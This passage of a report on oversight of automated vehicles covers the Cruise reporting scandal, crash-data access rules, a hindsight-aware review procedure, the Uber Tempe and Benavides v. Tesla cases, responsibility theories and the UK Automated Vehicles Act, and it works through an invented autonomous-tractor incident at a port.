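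Cruise had video and vehicle data showing all of this. The next day its staff met regulators and city officials and played a video, but they didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise had intended for officials to learn of the dragging from the video, but poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended at the first stop, which Cruise disputed.

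The consequences came from several authorities:

- The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both safety and misrepresentation.
- The California Public Utilities Commission imposed a penalty of $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 because Cruise's crash reports had omitted the dragging.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

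Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intent to deceive. The later admission makes that account seem too lenient.

Hash chaining would not have prevented this, because the company chose which parts of the data to describe and had no need to alter any of it. The port should require that, after any injury, investigators directly receive the complete record from the first trigger until the tractor has been made safe. A manager can add a summary but shouldn't be able to send it instead.

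### Who holds the record, and who reads it

If only the manufacturer holds the data, an injured person has to rely on a company that may be liable. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. If only the port holds the data, the manufacturer likewise has to rely on a party that may be liable. The port should therefore keep one copy on the tractor and another on its own server, and the insurer should hold the codes that verify both.

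Anyone who receives a copy must also be able to understand it. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation requires standard formats and explanatory information from the manufacturer. Without these, an investigator might receive thousands of entries such as "state 4, cause 17" with no key. Easy access also has risks. The IEEE (2023) standard for these recorders includes a way to lock the diagnostic port through which someone could reach the data.

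Laws differ on who may read the record. In the United States, a 2015 act makes the data in a crash recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, with exceptions including court orders and safety investigations. The act doesn't cover the larger logs that a manufacturer may upload to its own servers. Germany's rules for cars with a driver on board let third parties obtain the record of control changes if they need it for a legal claim after an accident. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Under the UN's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, published by UNECE, drivers must be able to see activations and deactivations on the vehicle's own display, although data-protection rules may restrict access to the times of these events.

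The port's record could also reveal how quickly each operator answers, when she looks away and how often she makes mistakes. If a manager used it to rank operators by speed, they would soon learn to press "accept" before they had understood the picture. People who expect punishment for a wrong stop may also hesitate to press the stop button.

Aviation has faced this conflict for decades. Cockpit voice recorders capture pilots' private conversations, and US law bars accident investigators from publishing the recordings, although they may release relevant parts of a transcript. The port could separate safety reviews from discipline, except in cases of deliberate misconduct, and store an operator number instead of a name. For attention monitoring, it could record "eyes off the screen for 4 seconds" and delete the video of her face unless there was an accident.

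The illustrative rules below limit each reader to what the job requires.

| Reader | What they may read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Her own entries and the pictures she saw | At any time |
| Shift supervisor | Current control states and open requests | During the shift |
| Safety reviewer | Full entries, with operator numbers but no names | After an incident, or in a random sample |
| Manufacturer | Sensor data, software states and faults, without operator numbers | When investigating a fault |
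| Accident investigator | Everything, including names | After an accident, with legal authority |

The port should delete routine records after six months but suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports an accident. Someone other than the shift supervisor should have the power to suspend deletion, because the investigator may need to examine her decisions. The system should also log each time anyone opens a record.

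## Judging an intervention afterwards

A good log shows what an operator did and when, but not whether anyone could reasonably have expected her to do better. After an accident, people tend to judge by the outcome and conclude that because somebody was hurt, a person with a stop button should have pressed it. The port needs a fairer method, and should use the same one whether a person overrode a machine, failed to override it or didn't answer its call.

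### The review procedure

The reviewer first corrects for differences between clocks and merges every record into a single timeline. The reviewer puts what the machine detected and what the person could see or hear in separate columns, because investigators easily assume the person knew whatever the machine recorded. The reviewer then asks six questions in order.

| Did the person have | Example of a "no" | Who must then explain |
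|---|---|---|
| Authority? | A ground worker wasn't allowed to move the tractor | Whoever assigned the permissions |
| Notice? | The call never appeared on the console | Whoever designed or maintained the alert |
| Information? | The video had frozen | Whoever supplied the display and the link |
| Time? | The operator had 2 seconds and needed 5 | Whoever relied on a person for that hazard |
| Working controls? | The stop command didn't reach the brakes | The manufacturer or the maintenance team |
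| Training? | The operator had never practised on a wet quay | Whoever put her on shift |

Whatever the answers, reviewers also need to know whether acting would have changed the outcome. If a tractor would have hit the van even after a perfect response, the operator's slowness didn't cause the damage, although she may still need more practice. Reviewers also need to know who set the conditions she worked under, such as the number of tractors, the length of the shift and which safeguards were switched off.

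Hindsight can distort every answer. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of events such as a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. People who were told how an event ended judged that ending more likely than people who weren't told did, and they couldn't set the knowledge aside when he asked them to.

The port can partly correct for this by showing ten other operators the same video up to the moment of decision, mixed with clips in which nothing went wrong. If only two press "stop", the operator under review did what most of her colleagues would have done. The port should also review some interventions that ended well, since a reckless override can succeed by luck.

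### Ten seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains enough data to build a shared timeline.

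| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
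| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path; begins a one-second suppression of braking, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Steers left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
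| 0.7 after | Still moving at 37 mph | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her past movement and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a sharper onset of braking than Uber allowed, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the collision was by then unavoidable within those limits, the car slowed gently, although braking as hard as the limits allowed would have reduced the force of the impact.

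#### What the operator could have done

Vasquez had authority to take over, and that was her main task. She could disengage the system at once by steering, braking or accelerating, and investigators found no mechanical defects. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians crossing in unexpected places, and had driven the route 73 times in automatic mode.

The car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to use. This doesn't excuse her, because Uber had instructed her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and find hazards herself. It would have excused an operator whose job was to wait for an alert. But without an earlier alert, nothing in the car would prompt her in time if her attention failed.

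In the car's own video, Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before the collision, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggests. In one test, a police officer driving at 5 mph spotted a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet. That officer was looking for a pedestrian, so the test overstates how far away an unsuspecting driver would notice one. But the investigators also established that nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg for the last 5.6 seconds before the collision.

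Of the six questions, whether the operator had enough time to intervene is the closest call. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. The investigators calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time, and estimated that an attentive operator had 2 to 4 seconds to begin responding. The 1.9-second figure looks cautious, because the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which leaves 173 feet, or roughly 2.6 seconds at 45 mph.

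The average takeover in the driving experiments described earlier took 2.72 seconds, but many of those drivers were busy with another task when the alarm sounded. Someone already watching the road should usually be faster. Braking a little late could still have saved Herzberg, because she was walking and might have cleared the car's path. An attentive operator would therefore probably have prevented the death.

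Vasquez was inattentive. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

The backup driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction at that time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said that the television programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The inward-facing camera didn't cover the area she was looking at, so its video doesn't show which phone it was. If the lawyers were right, Uber's own messaging system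 helped to distract her, although company policy banned phone use at the wheel.

#### What Uber could have done

The car's software also had a chance to reduce the harm. When it recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 m/s. The following rough calculation uses the investigators' data but isn't theirs:

- Full braking of 0.92 g, which police judged possible on that road, would have stopped the car in about 21 metres if it had taken effect at once.
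- Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² would have needed 27 metres, but would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph.
- Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under both limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

So removing only the one-second suppression would probably not have saved the pedestrian. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed emergency braking even when a collision was unavoidable.

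Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automatic driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the true benefit may have been smaller.

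About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second person in its test cars. The cars had cameras facing their operators, but Uber rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks found 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager.

Bruce Landsberg, the safety board's vice-chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". That judgment doesn't rest only on hindsight, because Uber had the evidence of those 18 violations before the crash. A company that knew its operators used phones could foresee that one of them would eventually miss something.

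The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors. The other factors were where Herzberg crossed the road, her impairment by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The board doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

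#### The criminal case

In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). The company had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). In 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

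Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her alone in the car. A post in the Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but she had agreed to watch the road and had several seconds to see Herzberg.

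### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the speed as about 62 mph, and Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, gives it as 65 mph.

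McGee had authority and working controls, and he would have seen the road if he had kept his eyes up. Tesla blamed him alone, arguing that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. But unlike Vasquez, he was a customer with no training in supervising a machine. He learned about Autopilot from the manual, the car's warnings, experience and advertising. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, argues that the company's marketing led him to expect the car to prevent a crash.

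In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The plaintiffs' expert recovered missing crash data, without which the jury might have had less evidence. Tesla had denied that the data existed, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. Quimbee reports that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. A reviewer would ask different questions about a system that detects a hazard and doesn't stop than about one that never detects it.

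The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the net compensation. If net compensation means Tesla's own $43 million share, the cap would be about $129 million. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also objected to making manufacturers liable for omitting features that aren't standard in the industry. The Chamber's case page lists the appeal as pending.

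Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the division of fault doesn't settle whether the award is justified, since punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved. A company can behave very badly and still cause less of the harm than a careless driver.

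The two cases ended differently partly because the criminal court in Arizona could judge only the person prosecutors had charged, while the civil jury in Miami could divide fault between a driver and a company. Dividing fault in this way is closer to what a safety review needs.

### Who is responsible when control is shared?

#### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know enough about it and control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If that behaviour harms someone, nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

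The Tempe crash offers little support, because although nobody chose to have the software mistake Herzberg for a vehicle, people did choose to discard her tracking history, limit the braking, disable Volvo's system and remove the second operator. They also knew that a prototype would make mistakes, so Uber was responsible for preparing so poorly for errors in general, even if it didn't predict this one. Benavides offers even less support, since Tesla told drivers to supervise Autopilot because it had limits.

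Matthias's argument is stronger for a machine that changes after its last test. Suppose a tractor learns from hundreds of operators' answers that dark shapes are usually harmless. No single answer was careless, and no engineer wrote the rule. Even so, somebody allowed the tractor to keep learning without another test, and reviewers could still question that person.

#### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would be wrongly blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

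The criminal outcome in Tempe appears to fit Elish's description, because prosecutors convicted the operator, Vasquez, and never charged the company. But Vasquez had more power to prevent the death than that description implies. She could have watched the road and probably stopped in time. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber deserved blame too, because it had designed a system that depended on her never being distracted and then seldom checked whether she was.

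Tesla tried to put all the blame on McGee, as Elish's account would suggest, but the jury didn't accept this. The account is most useful as a warning to reviewers to compare a person's share of the blame with the control they actually had, though it can't establish that the person was blameless.

#### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018, with two conditions:

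- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

The Tempe car failed the tracking condition. People have a strong reason not to hit anyone in the road, wherever they are crossing, but the software gave special treatment to crosswalks. The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez had learned about the system's limits and knew that her job was to compensate for them, so she formally met the condition. In practice, she stopped meeting it each time she looked down, and nobody at Uber was specifically assigned to notice.

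In Benavides, the car detected the stop sign but drove through it, which suggests a tracking failure, unless the car kept going because McGee was pressing the accelerator. If he misunderstood what Autopilot could do, he didn't meet the tracing condition either, and Tesla's engineers, who understood the system better, weren't in the car.

The definition still leaves a reviewer unsure whom to examine. Calvert (2025) tries to make the definition usable in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The paper compares work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, reviews related concepts, and builds a general framework from the principles it derives. The framework divides a system into its parts and identifies the people who influence each one, from those close to its operation to distant ones such as designers and regulators.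 Earlier work by Calvert and colleagues on automated driving went further by scoring how far each person could exert meaningful control.

For Tempe, this approach would start with Vasquez and move outward to the supervisors who could check her video, the engineers who limited the braking, the managers who removed the second operator, and the state that allowed the tests. The investigators identified much the same causes without using the theory. The approach is most useful for keeping reviewers from stopping at the first person on the list. A score would add little unless reviewers agreed on how to measure control.

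Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that the best-known demands for meaningful human control often don't specify what that control would look like in practice. He adds that some amount to a disguised ban, because they rule out any system that acts without a person watching. He argues that people can exercise control in advance by limiting where, when and how a system operates.

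Wood also doubts that a tracking failure means a loss of control. He imagines a smart thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, on a day when a visitor's illness makes the cold dangerous. The thermostat doesn't respond to his moral reason to keep the room warm, but it is still under his control, and his failure is one of duty to the visitor.

This is a useful correction when judging the Tempe crash. Uber chose the route, the speed and the braking rules, so the car's failure to allow for pedestrians in the road is evidence that Uber used its control badly, not that it had none. The comparison with a thermostat is limited, because people understand thermostats far better than prototype cars. Wood also writes mainly about weapons and assumes that the people deploying them act in good faith, which a reviewer can't take for granted.

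### How the UK divides liability around a transition demand

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle some of these questions before an accident. A car must have government authorisation confirming that it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", then answers for how the car drives. A person in the car who could take over is the "user in charge". How responsibility is divided between the company and the user depends on whether the car has asked the user to take over, which is called a transition demand, and on how the user responds.

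| Situation | User in charge | Company |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving itself and has made no demand | Can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but must stay fit to take over and remains responsible for matters such as insurance | Answers for how it drives |
| The car has made a demand and the time allowed hasn't run out | Keeps this immunity until they take over | Still answers for how it drives |
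| The user takes control | Is liable as an ordinary driver | Answers for any earlier failure by the car |
| The time runs out and the user hasn't responded | Loses the immunity, and may be prosecuted if, for example, the car causes an obstruction | Must have designed the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond |

A regulator can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but the company doesn't simply take on the driver's criminal liability. The Act creates separate offences for withholding safety information or giving false information. When a self-driving car causes an accident, a 2018 Act makes the insurer compensate injured people first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

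This is clearer than asking a jury to divide fault, but it depends on the demand giving people enough time to respond. A user who grabs the wheel half a second before a collision becomes the driver with almost no chance to drive well. A court would have to judge the user by what a careful driver could have done in that half second.

The immunity wouldn't have helped Vasquez or McGee, because both were using systems that needed constant supervision. It doesn't help anyone else yet either. The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

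### Reviewing one missed tractor escalation

At 02:14 one night in the invented port, tractor 31 drives over a dark object in its lane. The object is a steel jack, which the software had classified as an empty sack. It bursts a tyre, and the tractor blocks a crane for two hours. A remote operator had the tractor's video open at the time, and the shift report reads "operator failed to intervene". All the figures are illustrative.

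| Time | The tractor | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07.0 | At 5 m/s, detects an object 40 m ahead; scores "sack" at 0.78 and "tool" at 0.14 | Handling another call |
| 02:14:07.2 | Continues without calling | Handling another call |
| 02:14:09.0 | 30 m from the object | Opens the tractor's video for a routine check |
| 02:14:15.0 | Hits the jack | Watching |

The operator had authority to pause the tractor, working controls and the usual training, but she had no notice because the tractor never called her. Her video showed only an unidentifiable dark shape. To stop the tractor before it reached the jack, she had to press "pause" by 02:14:13.4, allowing 0.3 seconds for the link, 0.3 for the brakes to respond and 1 second for the last 5 metres at full speed. That deadline was 4.4 seconds after she opened the video, and the port's own time budget allows 5 seconds even for an operator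 who is already watching. Pausing in time would have saved the tyre, but the port couldn't reasonably expect her to do it.

The reviewer therefore has to find out why the tractor didn't call. The tractor is supposed to stop and call if more than one explanation scores above a threshold. The port had used a threshold of 0.20 for months, and that week its engineers had begun lowering it to 0.10 for night work, one tractor at a time. The log's field for the threshold in use is blank, and the version numbers don't reveal it because the control room can change the setting without a new software version.

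| Threshold in use | Did the rule require a call? | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No, because only "sack" passed | The tractor followed its rule. The engineers who approved 0.20 for night work must justify it. |
| 0.10 | Yes, because "sack" and "tool" both passed | A mandatory trigger failed. The manufacturer must explain why, and the port should stop using that software at night until it does. |
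| Not recorded | Unknown | The reviewer can clear the operator but can't choose between the engineers and the manufacturer. |

The log's threshold field is blank, although filling it would have taken a few bytes. The engineers can therefore suggest that the software ignored the new threshold, and the manufacturer can suggest that the tractor never received it. But the log does contain the operator's number and proof that she was watching, so a hurried manager might well leave the shift report as it is.
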